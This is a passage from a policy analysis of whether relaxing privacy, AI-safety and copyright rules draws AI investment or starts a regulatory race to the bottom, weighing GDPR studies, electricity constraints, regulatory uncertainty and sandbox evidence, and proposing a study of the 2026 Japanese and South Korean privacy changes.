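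Lancieri and colleagues doubt that EU rules will set the world standard for AI. If they are right, the tendency of countries to copy stricter rules will offer limited protection against a race to the bottom. But they also forecast fragmentation, which weakens the case that a race will happen, because governments that insist on their own rules are not all moving toward the same low standard.

### The cost of keeping a rule alone

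A government that keeps its rule after a neighbour relaxes its own may lose more than the rule protects. In the earlier example, the government ends with 53 if it keeps the rule and 55 if it relaxes it. The difference is small because keeping the rule still gives residents the full 15 of protection, as a limit on local air pollution would.

A rule on the safety of AI models may protect much less if only one country has it. Suppose a country restricts its own developers, but two-thirds of the danger comes from foreign companies' models. Residents then keep 5 of the 15, and keeping the rule leaves the country with 43 instead of 55.

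Abiri would reply that the loss is smaller than it appears, since companies in the stricter country can soon catch up. That reassures a government concerned about technology, but is less reassuring if the country has lost a chip plant that will stay abroad for decades. A better answer is that if countries would lose a lot by acting alone, they have a reason to act together, through an agreement that lets each check that the other is keeping its rule.

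Another objection is that the rules under threat may not deserve protection. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warns that industry can capture AI safety rules too. Established companies may welcome expensive requirements that new competitors cannot afford. Where industry has captured a rule, it protects incumbents more than the public, and a race that removes it does some good. People who fear a race therefore have to defend particular rules rather than regulation in general.

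### Evidence that would confirm a race

Some of the relaxations of 2025 and 2026 fit the race argument better than others. Governments competing for investment should mainly loosen rules that companies can escape by moving. The privacy changes in Japan and the EU fit badly because those laws also apply to companies abroad. South Korea's proposed exemptions for chip researchers fit better, since employers openly compare the country with places that have more flexible hours. But the bills had stalled by late November, so competitive pressure had not been enough to pass them.

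To make their case about a particular rule, people who fear a race would need to show that governments relaxed it in response to each other and would have kept it if their rivals had. They would also need to show that the investment mostly moved from one place to another, and that people lost more protection than the new investment was worth. Evidence that relaxing rules attracts no investment would not support their case, because governments would then have nothing to compete for, and one that relaxed a valuable rule could correct that mistake on its own.

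## The case that other things decide where AI investment goes

Some researchers doubt that relaxing protective rules moves investment, an assumption shared by people who want to relax the rules and people who fear a race to the bottom. These researchers argue that protective rules are rarely the binding constraint, meaning the factor that limits investment, so relaxing them usually changes little. For example, a looser privacy law will not help a data centre open sooner if it cannot get a grid connection until 2034.

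### Europe fell behind before the GDPR

*Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, points out that the EU's share of world spending on high-tech research and development fell from 22% in 2003 to 18% in 2013. The US share fell proportionally much less, from 55% to 53%. The GDPR has applied only since 2018, so it cannot have caused the EU's decline. Bruegel blames European industry's focus on mid-tech products such as cars.

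Despite this timing, later laws could still be partly responsible, because a region can fall behind for one reason and stay behind for another. Many of the laws that Draghi complained about came after 2013.

Bruegel also compares the EU with China, where companies must train chatbots on government-approved information, follow strict content rules and limit the data they send abroad. Regulators there keep issuing new decrees, which makes the rules hard to predict. Yet China attracted more than twice as much private AI investment as the EU between 2013 and 2024. The table also shows those sums per resident and the 2025 figures from the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*.

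| | Private AI investment, 2013–2024 | Per resident | AI venture capital, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $471bn | about $1,400 | $194bn |
| China | $119bn | about $85 | $13.9bn |
| EU | about $50bn | about $110 | $15.8bn |

China's lead over the EU disappears after adjusting for population, and in 2025 the EU was slightly ahead in venture capital. The venture capital figures cover only one kind of funding, and five deals made up about a quarter of the world total, so a country's figure can change sharply from year to year. The comparison supports the claim that strict rules do not prevent a large AI industry, but it cannot show how much larger China's industry would be under lighter rules.

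Britain is a better test of the GDPR, because it kept a very similar privacy law when it left the EU. Its AI firms raised $13.8 billion of venture capital in 2025, nearly as much as those in the 27 EU countries combined, although about half of it came from three deals. But Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so its success is stronger evidence about privacy law than about EU rules as a whole.

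### Bradford's explanation

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2024) attributes Europe's lack of companies comparable to Google and Facebook to four weaknesses other than regulation. Europe regulated the digital economy lightly until about 2010, but no comparable European company appeared in the years when Google (1998) and Facebook (2004) started.

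One such factor is the EU's fragmented single market, which Draghi also blamed. A start-up in Denmark soon runs out of local customers, and each new country it enters brings another language, another tax registration and more national requirements. In 2015, only 4% of the digital services that people in the EU used came from another EU country. Bradford thinks the GDPR helps here because it is a single law.

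Europe also lacks investors who will fund a young company's later growth. European start-ups can often raise their first money, but the ratio of European to American venture capital is about half as high in late funding rounds as in early ones. University endowments and pension funds supply much of the American money. Most European universities have no large endowment, and the law largely keeps European pension funds out of such risky investments.

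The third weakness is bankruptcy law. Founders often rely on their own savings and credit at first, and in much of Europe a failed founder stays in debt for longer and keeps fewer possessions. That discourages people from starting a risky company or trying again. In an OECD comparison that Bradford cites, the personal consequences of failure were mildest in the United States, Canada and Turkey, and among the most severe in the Czech Republic, Sweden and Portugal. Bankruptcy law can't explain much on its own, because Turkey has not become a technology power and Sweden produced Spotify.

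Finally, Europe attracts fewer skilled migrants. Bradford cites a count in which 60% of top AI researchers worked at US institutions and 11% in Europe. More than half of those in the United States were immigrants or foreign nationals. No single visa lets recruits from outside the EU move freely among all its member states.

Bradford concedes that it is hard to measure how much each factor contributes to Europe's lag. She can therefore show that rules are not the only cause, but not that their effect is small.

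Her account of pension funds also partly supports the other side. Limits on what these funds may buy are protective rules, because they guard savers against losing their pensions. The United States relaxed its limits in the late 1970s, and by some estimates the money entrusted to venture capital funds then rose tenfold. Congress cut the tax on capital gains in the same period, so the relaxation may not explain the whole increase. But if it explains even half, relaxing a pension rule did a great deal for American technology.

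### Electricity and the choice of site

Area Development's *40th Annual Corporate, 22nd Annual Consultants Survey Results* found that in 2026, 98.5% of consultants who help companies choose sites rated the availability of electric power as important, and 82.6% as very important. Techstrong IT's *AI Data Center Boom Runs Into Power Shortages and Local Resistance* reports a Bloom Energy finding that 84% of data-centre operators put power first, though Bloom sells on-site power systems and benefits from that message.

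Electricity matters so much because developers can build a data centre far sooner than they can connect it to the grid. Construction takes one to two years, according to IEA's *Overcoming energy constraints is key to delivering on Europe's data centre goals* (2025), but the average wait for a grid connection is seven to ten years in Europe's main hubs (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin). In Italy the wait is about three years, according to The Star's *Poor grid planning could shift Europe's data centre geography, report says* (2025).

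Developers are responding by building elsewhere. *Grids for data centres*, by the energy think tank Ember, projects that the five hubs' share of European capacity will fall from 62% to 51% by 2035. Denmark's grid operator began building substations for data centres in 2017, and the country's data centre capacity then grew by 26% a year for five years. The French AI company Mistral is investing €1.2 billion in a site in Sweden, attracted by cheap, low-carbon electricity, according to Interface's *From Chips to Grids*.

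The GDPR applies equally in Frankfurt, Copenhagen and Stockholm, so it cannot explain why a developer prefers one of these cities to another. It could still affect how much investment Europe attracts overall. Europe's share of the world's data-centre capacity fell from more than 25% in 2015 to 15% in 2024, and the GDPR took effect during that period. The IEA attributes the fall to faster growth in the United States and China, but this does not explain why capacity grew faster there.

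Britain has had setbacks on two large projects this year. In one, Microsoft withdrew in October from Nscale's data centre, the largest in the country, over concerns about its power supply. Collins (2026) reported in *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* that Microsoft was the only publicly announced customer. The energy regulator says the queue of projects waiting for a grid connection has grown from 41 to 125 gigawatts. At least 80 gigawatts of that is for data centres, many of them speculative, according to Bambridge (2026), in *UK energy regulator demands guarantees to stem ‘speculative’ data centers*.

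The other project was Stargate UK, which OpenAI had planned to start with about 8,000 AI chips in north-east England. When it paused the project in April, OpenAI said it would proceed under the "right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reported that industrial electricity in Britain costs more than four times as much as in the United States, Finland, Norway or Sweden.

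OpenAI pulled back from its Norwegian project soon afterwards. *Europe is hungry for AI data centres* (Hajdari, 2026) quotes the Interface study as attributing both decisions to high electricity prices. That explanation is hard to believe for Norway, where power costs less than a quarter of the British price. OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans before selling shares to the public, which could explain either decision.

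### When a power shortage makes a rule bind

Electricity and rules overlap as explanations, because rules affect how quickly a grid can grow. The OECD's *Wired for power* (2026) describes the grid's ability to carry large new loads as an important binding constraint on AI, and adds that easing this constraint also requires better regulation. Some of the rules that slow new power lines and wind farms protect residents or wildlife.

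A shortage of grid power can also turn a rule that would otherwise hardly matter into an obstacle. Developers in the United States and Europe are planning their own gas-fired plants because they can't wait for a grid connection, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). Those plants may need major air permits, which is the problem xAI ran into in Memphis and Southaven. If the grid had been ready, the permit rules would have had little effect on the company. A government that builds grid connections faster therefore reduces the pressure to relax its pollution rules.

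American lawyers who advise developers already think rules matter more than they used to. Prisco (2026), in *Data center site selection strategy update*, argues that legislation, regulation and community action now shape the choice of US sites as much as access to power does. In Foley & Lardner's *2026 Data Center Development Report* (2026), a survey of more than 100 people in the industry, permitting was the obstacle developers named most often, at 53%. Yet developers, equipment providers and operators all expected energy to be the greatest obstacle between now and 2030. "Permitting" can also mean anything from a pollution limit or a zoning vote to a slow planning office, and a government can hire more planners without weakening any protection.

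### Uncertainty and the value of waiting

A separate argument is that companies mind strict rules less than not knowing what the rules will be or how authorities will enforce them. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen reviewed research on both strictness and uncertainty in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Brookings Institution, 2026). They found the evidence on strict rules mixed, including the studies of the GDPR, but the evidence that uncertainty discourages investment much more consistent, especially for small firms. In medical technology, for example, the first device of a new kind spends about a third longer in the US approval process than later ones, and the delay shrinks when regulators publish objective guidance.

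A company can often delay an investment but cannot undo it afterwards. Suppose a project costs 100 and will pay 130 if the government adopts a light rule or 90 if it adopts a heavy one. The two rules are equally likely, and the company will know in a year which one it faces.

| | Light rule | Heavy rule | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest now | +30 | −10 | 10 |
| Wait, then invest only under a light rule | +30 | 0 | 15 |

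A gain of 15 a year from now is worth 13.6 today if the company discounts the future at 10% a year. That is still more than 10, so the company waits even though investing now would be profitable on average, and in half of all cases it never builds.

Now suppose the government settles on a rule under which the project is certain to pay 110. The average payment is unchanged, but the company gains 10 by investing now and only 9.1 by waiting, so it invests at once. It would do the same under any settled rule that left it with more than 100. Even a rule under which the project pays 102, which is much stricter than the light rule, brings the investment sooner than an even chance of getting the light rule.

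Strictness still matters, though. If the government settles on the heavy rule, the project pays 90 and the company never invests, however clear the rule is. Uncertainty also has to be considerable to cause a delay. In this example, the company stops waiting once it is about 79% sure the rule will be light.

Waiting may also cost more in AI than in most industries. A company that waits a year can lose customers to a rival or lose its place in the queue for electricity. If the delay would cost it more than 3.6 in today's money, the difference between 13.6 and 10, it invests immediately despite the risk. The argument is therefore strongest for investments that are expensive, hard to reverse and not urgent. It applies better to a chip plant meant to run for decades than to a start-up trying to release a product before its competitors.

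### How a proposed relaxation can delay investment

By the same reasoning, a government can delay investment by trying to relax a rule. Suppose a project pays 110 under a settled rule, and the government proposes a looser rule under which the project would pay 130. Opponents use the reopened law to demand a stricter rule, under which it would pay 90. A company that was ready to build now has a reason to wait for the outcome, and may wait three years if parliament takes that long to decide.

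A company would wait for a lighter rule only if it could regret having built early. If the worst outcome were that the existing rule survived, the company could build now and benefit from the lighter rule if it came. In that case, it would wait only if it wanted to build something different under the lighter rule, such as a model trained on real customer records instead of pseudonymised ones.

The EU's data rules could cause both kinds of delay. Parliament may take until February 2027 to reach a position, and national governments have already changed their minds about the article on AI training. Developers planning a European dataset have had little reason to commit to one design. Businesses had good reason to warn that reopening the GDPR could create uncertainty.

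British copyright law has been unsettled since ministers proposed their exception for AI training in 2022. They dropped that plan and then favoured an exception that would let authors opt out, but most respondents to the consultation rejected it, and the government has put off any change. The Next Web takes copyright to be the regulation OpenAI had in mind when it paused Stargate UK. But OpenAI's statement did not mention copyright, and the project was meant more for running models in Britain than for training them, so the dispute was probably a secondary reason at most.

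Policies that companies want can still leave them uncertain. The British government has promised faster grid connections for strategically important data centres, but lawyers quoted in Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* said that doubt about the conditions could complicate investment. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen make the same complaint about President Trump's order against "burdensome" state AI laws. The order set up a task force to challenge such laws, and until the challenges are over, companies won't know which ones they will have to obey.

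A relaxation that passes quickly and has broad support also removes uncertainty, so none of this favours strict rules over lenient ones. But if the opposition promises to reverse the relaxation after the next election, companies remain almost as unsure as before, and people lose the protection in the meantime.

### Success despite the rules

Defenders of relaxing rules reply that China and California may have succeeded despite their rules. China has an enormous home market, and its censorship laws helped drive out Google and Meta, which left more room for domestic companies. California has engineers, investors and universities that no other place can match. Companies will accept burdensome rules to be there, as Waymo does with the state's permits for self-driving cars.

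The reply is sound but limited. Suppose California would attract 100 units of investment without a rule and attracts 90 with it, while a lenient state with fewer engineers attracts 20. Comparing 90 with 20 makes the rule look harmless, but California has lost 10 units. A place with fewer advantages might lose more from the same rule, because companies have less reason to stay. Evidence from the strongest locations is therefore a poor guide to how much investment a weaker one would lose. But pointing out that California is rich does not establish that the rule reduced investment there.

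A factor that matters little overall can also be decisive for one kind of firm. Bruegel accepts that regulation can burden small companies disproportionately. A company that develops software for hospitals may need patient records more than cheap electricity, and a rule on health data could determine whether it exists. Its investment might be only a few million euros, too little to show up in national totals dominated by a handful of billion-dollar deals.

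Surveys of data-centre developers can mislead for a different reason. A developer might consider 40 sites and find that only five can supply enough power by 2028. It would truthfully call power the most important factor, but taxes, land prices and permit rules would decide among those five. CBRE's *2026 North American Data Center Investor Intentions Survey* fits this pattern, since most of the ten markets that investors like best offer tax incentives as well as land and fairly cheap power. Relaxing a rule could then decide which site a developer picks, as incentives often do.

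### If s and g are both close to zero

If other things decide where AI investment goes, relaxing a rule in the two-country model brings little diverted investment, s, and little new investment, g. With s and g at 1 each and the value of protection, p, still at 15, a government that relaxes its rule alone ends with 52 instead of 65. If its neighbour has already relaxed, it gets 51 by following and 64 by keeping its rule. There is no prisoner's dilemma, so a government that knows the true values needs no treaty to keep its rule.

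That conclusion holds only if p is large. If a rule protects almost nobody, a government should drop it to save companies the cost of complying, whether or not any investment follows. According to the uncertainty argument, a government can also raise g without changing p, because clear guidance can bring investment forward while the rule stays the same.

People who hold this view need cases in which one place relaxed a rule, a similar place kept it, and investment in the two then differed little, even among the firms that the rule restricted most. Evidence that electricity or capital matters is not enough. Both places should also have had electricity and capital to spare, because relaxing a rule might have no effect during a shortage but some effect once the shortage ends. The measurement also has to be fairly precise. If p is 4, relaxing the rule is a mistake when s and g are both zero and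 worthwhile when g is 5, so a study has to distinguish those two cases to settle the question.

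## What studies show about rules and technology investment

Most evidence on how digital rules affect investment comes from laws that made the rules stricter, especially the GDPR. Researchers usually compare places a new law covers with places it doesn't, and their results depend heavily on which places they choose and how they measure the change.

### How difference-in-differences can mislead

Difference-in-differences compares how an outcome changed in a place that changed a rule with how it changed in a similar place that did not. Suppose a country relaxes a rule and its AI investment rises from 10 to 16, while the average among similar countries that kept the rule rises from 20 to 30. Investment in the country that relaxed the rule grew by a larger percentage (60% against 50%) but a smaller amount (6 against 10).

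The two answers rest on different guesses about what would have happened without the relaxation. If the country had grown at the same rate as its peers, it would have reached 15, so the relaxation raised the figure by 1. If it had grown by the same amount, it would have reached 20, so the relaxation lowered the figure by 4. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but researchers can check whether the countries' figures moved together in earlier years, either in percentages or in amounts. They should also choose the measure before they see the results.

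The method also counts diverted investment twice. In the two-country example, a government that relaxes its rule alone gains 17 (12 diverted and 5 new), while its neighbour loses 12. A researcher comparing the two would find a gap of 29, although only 5 is new investment. The error shrinks if the losses are spread widely. If the 12 came equally from 12 countries, each would lose 1 and the gap would be 18, close to the 17 that the relaxing country gained, though 12 of that 17 would still come from other countries.

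### Venture capital after the GDPR

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared venture deals in the EU with those in the United States and the rest of the world from January 2014 to April 2019, a period that included almost a year of enforcement. The monthly number of EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The fall was about 31% for start-ups that relied more on data and 30.3% for companies up to three years old.

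This pattern makes the GDPR a likely cause, since a general European slowdown would have been less likely to hit data-heavy companies hardest. The comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, which suggests that investors did not mainly move their money from Europe to the United States. Such a shift should have made the gap with the United States wider than the gap with the rest of the world.

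In a later paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined which investors had pulled back. They compared 24 European countries with the US states, using 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019. After enforcement began, the number of European deals led by US investors fell by 20.6% relative to the comparison group, and the amount invested in them fell by 13.2%. Counting every deal with at least one US investor, they estimated that Europe lost about $1.58 billion a year.

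European investors pulled back less. The number of deals they led in Europe fell by 13% and the value by 4.5%, but the statistical evidence for both figures is weak. The evidence is stronger for a fall of about 9% in the number of deals involving only European investors. Jia and colleagues think distance explains the difference, because an investor in California finds it harder than one in Berlin to judge whether a German start-up complies with the GDPR. US investors also became more likely to join deals led by a European investor.

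The fall in deals involving US investors reached 26% during the first ten months but had shrunk to about 15% by the end of 2019. Some of the original drop therefore probably happened because investors were still learning how the law worked.

Some of the missing money may have gone to American start-ups. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of the paper by NBER, the US research organisation that issued it, includes a graph of monthly deals by US investors. Between 2014 and the end of the period, their deals in Europe fell from about 80 a month to 50, while their deals at home rose from about 200 to 350. Even if all 30 lost European deals had moved to the United States, they would explain only a fifth of the increase there. Counting moved deals as both a European loss and an American gain therefore probably exaggerated the percentage gap only a little.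 The graph doesn't show whether those 30 deals moved or were not made at all, so it is unclear how much of Europe's loss was also a loss to the world.

The same graph shows that European investors also made fewer deals in the United States, down from about 500 a month to 360. A European privacy law is unlikely to explain this drop in American deals, so something else must also have been holding these investors back.

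Johnson (2023) reviewed this literature in *Economic research on privacy regulation* and found that a key difficulty was the lack of a suitable comparison group. American start-ups with European users must also obey the GDPR, so if the law reduced their funding too, comparing European start-ups with them understates its effect in Europe. If investors moved money from European to American start-ups, the comparison overstates the effect. Johnson found that most studies reported harm to firms, and that some documented real improvements in privacy.

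### Effects on data use, costs and profits

A fall in venture deals shows that investors became more cautious, but not how the GDPR affected companies themselves. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) measured this with seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. It compared EU firms with similar US firms in the same industry, excluding multinationals so that the GDPR clearly applied to only one group. Two years after enforcement began, the EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than the comparison predicted.

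Lawmakers wanted firms to limit their use of personal data, and a firm that stores less data isn't necessarily worse off. To find the cost to firms, Demirer and colleagues estimated how firms combine data and computing. They concluded that firms behaved as if the GDPR had made data 22% more expensive, which is close to Draghi's figure of about 20%.

Data make up a small part of what most firms spend. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR raised total production costs by about 0.6% for software firms, 0.2% for services and 0.1% for manufacturers. For EU firms in those industries, this came to €18.1 billion a year, or about €40 per EU resident. If residents value all of the GDPR's privacy protection at more than that, the law is worth its production costs, though the estimate omits other costs such as lost innovation. Relaxing a single article would recover only part of the €40.

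Research on profits has caused some confusion because the results changed between versions of the same paper. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) reported that profits fell by 8% and sales by 2% among firms exposed to the law. Amazon still gives those figures on its European website. The published version (Frey and Presidente, 2024) found no significant effect on profits or sales across all firms. Among technology firms, it found that profits fell by 2.1% and sales did not change.

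The published version is more careful than the working paper, which measured exposure by an industry's total sales to the EU. Frey and Presidente now counted only sales to European households, whose data the GDPR is most likely to cover, and adjusted for changes in the European economy. They also left EU companies out of the main analysis, which used 276,638 firms in 31 other countries. The 2.1% is the effect of one standard deviation of exposure (a statistical measure of how widely firms differ), not the average loss across all technology firms. The fall began in 2017, as firms prepared for the law, and was no longer statistically significant from 2019. Frey and Presidente do not insist that the GDPR caused the fall.

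Their sample also supports the point that a company cannot escape the GDPR by leaving Europe. These firms were already outside the EU, but the law still appears to have cost them money because they sold to Europeans.

### Stricter rules and more data centres

Some privacy rules may even attract investment. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, studied laws that make it harder to send personal data abroad. They identified 63 countries that had adopted restrictions at least as strict as the GDPR's and compared new data centres there with those in countries that had not adopted them, or had not yet.

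In economies of above-median size, about 1.2 more data centres opened each year after the law than the comparison predicted, an increase of roughly 40%. There was no measurable change in smaller economies. The estimate for all countries together was positive but too imprecise to support a conclusion. Kässi and Lehdonvirta ran the same test on cryptocurrency data centres, which process little personal data, and found no effect, which makes a general building boom a less likely explanation.

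This and the finding that EU firms cut their computing can both be true, because domestic computing can rise while the total falls. Suppose a country's firms use 100 units of computing and buy 30 of them at home. A new law makes computing more expensive, so they cut their total to 85, but the law also requires them to do half of that at home. Their domestic computing rises from 30 units to 42.5.

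In this example the country gains 12.5 units while the rest of the world loses 27.5, so all of its gain is diverted investment. Kässi and Lehdonvirta found no sign that neighbouring countries lost data centres, but they could not test for losses further away. Such distant losses are more likely, because a firm that stops sending data abroad may have been using a data centre on another continent.

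A government that relaxed its limits on sending data abroad might therefore lose data centres. The 2026 changes in Japan and South Korea mainly concern what firms may do with data, not where they keep it, so this result is little help in predicting the effects of those changes. It does show that privacy rules vary too much for a single estimate of their effect on investment.

### AI start-ups after the AI Act proposal

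The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, years before companies had to comply with it. A thesis completed in Italy in December 2025 compared the founding of AI start-ups in the EU and the United States before and after the proposal, using data on more than 55,000 start-ups from 2005 to 2023. The number of new start-ups in the EU fell relative to the United States after the proposal, and the result held in several checks. The thesis applied the same method to the GDPR and found only a slight and temporary effect on the founding of AI companies.

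If the AI Act caused the decline, it did so through expectations, because the data end before any of its duties applied. Founders may have feared the cost of the future law or not known what it would require.

But other events after April 2021 also affected the two places differently. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised energy prices much more in Europe. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off an investment boom centred on California. Any comparison that ends in 2023 includes the start of that boom, which would have widened the gap even if the Commission had never proposed a law.

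A more convincing test would compare European start-ups whose products the proposal classed as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, with European start-ups whose products would face few new rules. Both groups faced the same energy prices and were equally far from California. If the proposal caused the decline, the first group should have shrunk more.

### Why relaxing a rule may not reverse the effect

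All these studies measure what happened when a rule became stricter. There are several reasons to expect relaxing a rule to have a smaller effect. Even if the GDPR cut venture deals by a quarter, relaxing it may not bring all of them back.

Firms have already paid much of the cost of complying with existing rules. Suppose a compliance system costs €300,000 to set up and €20,000 a year to run. At a discount rate of 10%, running it indefinitely has a present cost of €200,000, so the rule originally cost the firm €500,000. If the government repeals the rule, the firm saves only the €200,000, because it cannot recover the setup cost.

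Evidence on the GDPR suggests that one-off costs were important. Frey and Presidente found that affected technology firms had higher exceptional expenses but no significant rise in operating expenses, and that the effect on profits faded within about a year. But the firms' wage bills rose, perhaps because they hired data protection staff. Relaxing the rules could reduce that cost.

A future start-up has not yet paid anything to comply, so it would save the full €500,000 in the example. New companies were also among the hardest hit when the GDPR took effect. If relaxing a privacy rule does attract investment, the effect should therefore appear first among new companies. They might still save less than earlier start-ups spent, because they can now buy privacy software that did not exist in 2018.

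Companies and people have also settled elsewhere. A founder who moved to California in 2019 now has employees, customers and investors there, and will not return just because the reason for leaving has gone. International companies may keep their compliance systems anyway, because a procedure they no longer need in one country may still be needed in many others. Demirer and colleagues cite a count of 157 countries with data privacy laws by early 2022.

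There is less to recover, too. By the end of 2019, investors had already made up part of the initial fall in US-backed deals.

The studies of venture deals end in 2019, before the boom in generative AI, and personal data may be worth more to companies now. At that time, far fewer firms wanted millions of customer conversations to train a model. Relaxing a data rule in 2027 could matter more to AI developers than the original restriction did in 2018, even if most other firms hardly notice. Studies of the GDPR cannot settle this, so direct evidence on relaxations is more useful.

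### Britain's financial sandbox

The best direct evidence comes from the UK financial regulator's sandbox, which lifts some normal rules for selected companies. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) compares how much money financial technology companies raised before and after joining. Companies joined in groups at different times, so the researchers could compare those already inside with similar ones that had not joined.

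Joining the program increased a company's chance of raising any capital by 50%, in addition to the 15% rise in capital that Abiri mentions. Members were also more likely to survive and filed more patents. The regulator chose which companies to admit and may have picked better ones. Comparing early entrants with later ones reduces this problem because the regulator chose both groups. However, a company might also apply just when it is ready to grow.

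It is unclear how much of the gain came from looser rules. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, an earlier version of the study, identified two channels. Companies faced lower regulatory costs or less uncertainty, and investors had less reason to worry about what they did not know, since a regulator had examined the company. A government that only repealed a rule would provide the first benefit but not the second. South Korea's new privacy law is closer to the sandbox than Japan's is, because South Korea's regulator will examine each project before approving it.

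The extra 15% might also have been money that other British start-ups would otherwise have raised. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) found that after one company joined the sandbox, more start-ups entered the same industry and existing ones raised more money. This is good evidence that the money wasn't diverted from other British start-ups in the same industry, but investors could still have moved it from other industries or from start-ups in Berlin or New York.

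Ojeda Plasencia (2023), in a thesis on financial technology funding from 2013 to 2021, found no significant relationship between sandboxes and the equity that companies raised. A sandbox admits few companies, so it can help them without visibly changing total funding. If 50 out of 2,000 similar companies raised 15% more, total funding would rise by less than 0.4%, far too little to distinguish from normal variation. The result is therefore consistent with the British studies, but it suggests that a small scheme will not transform a country's industry.

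### Japan's copyright exception

Japan relaxed its copyright law for machine learning in 2018. Article 30-4 lets companies use protected works without the owner's permission if they do not aim to enjoy the ideas or feelings the works express (Chambers, *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, 2026). A developer can therefore copy novels to teach a model sentence structure, but not to let people read them.

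Japan's copyright exception is more likely to attract investment than relaxing privacy rules. Unlike the privacy laws, copyright law generally applies where the copying takes place, so an American company has to do its copying in Japan to benefit.

According to WIPR's *Is Japan Still A Machine Learning Paradise*, Japan's copyright exception attracted the attention of AI developers worldwide. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) noted that many people see Japanese copyright law as "developer-friendly", but advised foreign investors to check carefully whether a Japanese AI start-up complies with copyright and personal data law. Neither of these observations measures AI investment in Japan.

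Measuring the effect would be difficult. The exception came about four years before generative AI created a huge demand for text and images, so comparing 2017 with 2020 could miss the effect entirely. Comparing 2017 with 2024 would also include the effects of the worldwide boom, Japanese subsidies and changes in other countries' copyright laws. Comparing Japan with the EU would not isolate the effect either, because the EU adopted its own exceptions for text and data mining in 2019.

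WIPR also describes an official interpretation that appears to narrow the exception. Under this interpretation, the exception does not apply if even one of a developer's purposes is to let people enjoy the original works. A company that planned its training in Japan around the broader reading would be less sure that the exception covers it, so researchers cannot treat the exception as a single permanent change in 2018.

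Researchers cannot separate new investment from diverted investment without knowing where companies would otherwise have trained their models. Japan would record the same spending on computing whether it came from a Japanese start-up that could not have afforded licences or from an American developer that moved a training run from Oregon to Osaka, but only the start-up's spending would be new investment.

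### A test for Japan and South Korea

Researchers have a chance to design a better study of the 2026 privacy changes, because they can plan the comparison before the changes take effect. The earliest date is early 2027 in South Korea, and Japan's changes take effect by July 2028.

The main outcome should be the number of venture deals for AI companies that depend on personal data, such as developers of medical or voice software. Counting deals prevents a single billion-dollar investment from deciding the result. AI companies that need little personal data, such as those designing chips or writing code, provide a second comparison within each country. Subsidies and a general AI boom should help both groups, but the privacy changes should mainly help the companies that depend on personal data. METI, Japan's economy ministry, has researched venture investment in advanced technology and regional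 start-up funding, and this research could provide some of the data.

Taiwan, Singapore, Australia and Canada could serve as comparison countries if they keep their privacy rules for AI unchanged. The EU is unsuitable because it may relax its rules during the same period. Japan and South Korea should not be each other's main comparison, because they compete for some of the same investors.

Suppose that data-dependent AI companies and other AI companies each start with 100 deals, both in South Korea and in the comparison countries. In South Korea, deals rise to 180 for data-dependent companies and 150 for the others, a gap of 20%. In the comparison countries, they rise to 140 and 130, a gap of about 8%. Dividing 1.20 by 1.08 gives an effect of about 11%.

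The baseline should run from 2023 to the end of 2025, before either parliament voted. Researchers should treat the months between the vote and the start date separately, since some investors reacted to the GDPR before authorities could enforce it. Three years of results would run to early 2030 for South Korea and to mid-2031 at the latest for Japan.

| View | Data-dependent AI companies in Japan or South Korea | Nearby comparison countries | Further evidence needed |
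|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxing rules brings worthwhile investment | Clear rise | No matching fall | Residents gain more than the protection they lose |
| Relaxing rules starts a race to the bottom | Clear rise | Fall of similar size | Neighbours relax the same rule in response, and people lose more than the new investment brings |
| Other things decide where investment goes | Almost no change, with a small margin of error | Almost no change | Electricity and capital were available |

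To detect diversion, researchers could compare Taiwan and Singapore with Canada, which is less likely to lose investment to Japan or South Korea. If deals fall in Taiwan and Singapore but not in Canada, some of the gain in Japan or South Korea probably came from them.

The strength of the evidence for the third view depends heavily on the margin of error. An estimate of zero, give or take 5%, would be strong evidence that the privacy rules had not been holding investment back. An estimate of zero, give or take 30%, would be compatible with all three views, and that result is quite possible because some countries have so few deals.

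Researchers should also check Japanese firms' published notices and the South Korean regulator's reports to see whether companies use the new rules at all. If few do, the relaxations can't explain a large rise in investment. The Japanese notices may also show that some foreign developers use Japanese data but invest at home. That investment could add to the world total, but a study that counted only deals in Japan would miss it.

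Investment figures don't measure the value of protection, so researchers need to start measuring it before the rules change. They could ask people in both countries how much compensation they would want for letting firms train AI on their medical or phone records. They could then use complaints, data leaks and cases of models repeating personal details to check whether the harm was greater than people had expected.

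## How earlier races in company law, credit and banking turned out

Results from Japan and South Korea will take years, but three earlier races are old enough to show who gained, who lost and whether governments restored the rules. American states competed to register companies, and later to host credit card lenders. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Britain and Iceland supervised their banks lightly while the industry grew.

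### New Jersey and Delaware

An American company can register in any state, wherever it does business. That state's law governs directors' duties and shareholders' votes, and the state collects a yearly franchise tax. To move its registration to another state, a company needs a shareholder vote and some paperwork, but it doesn't have to relocate any staff.

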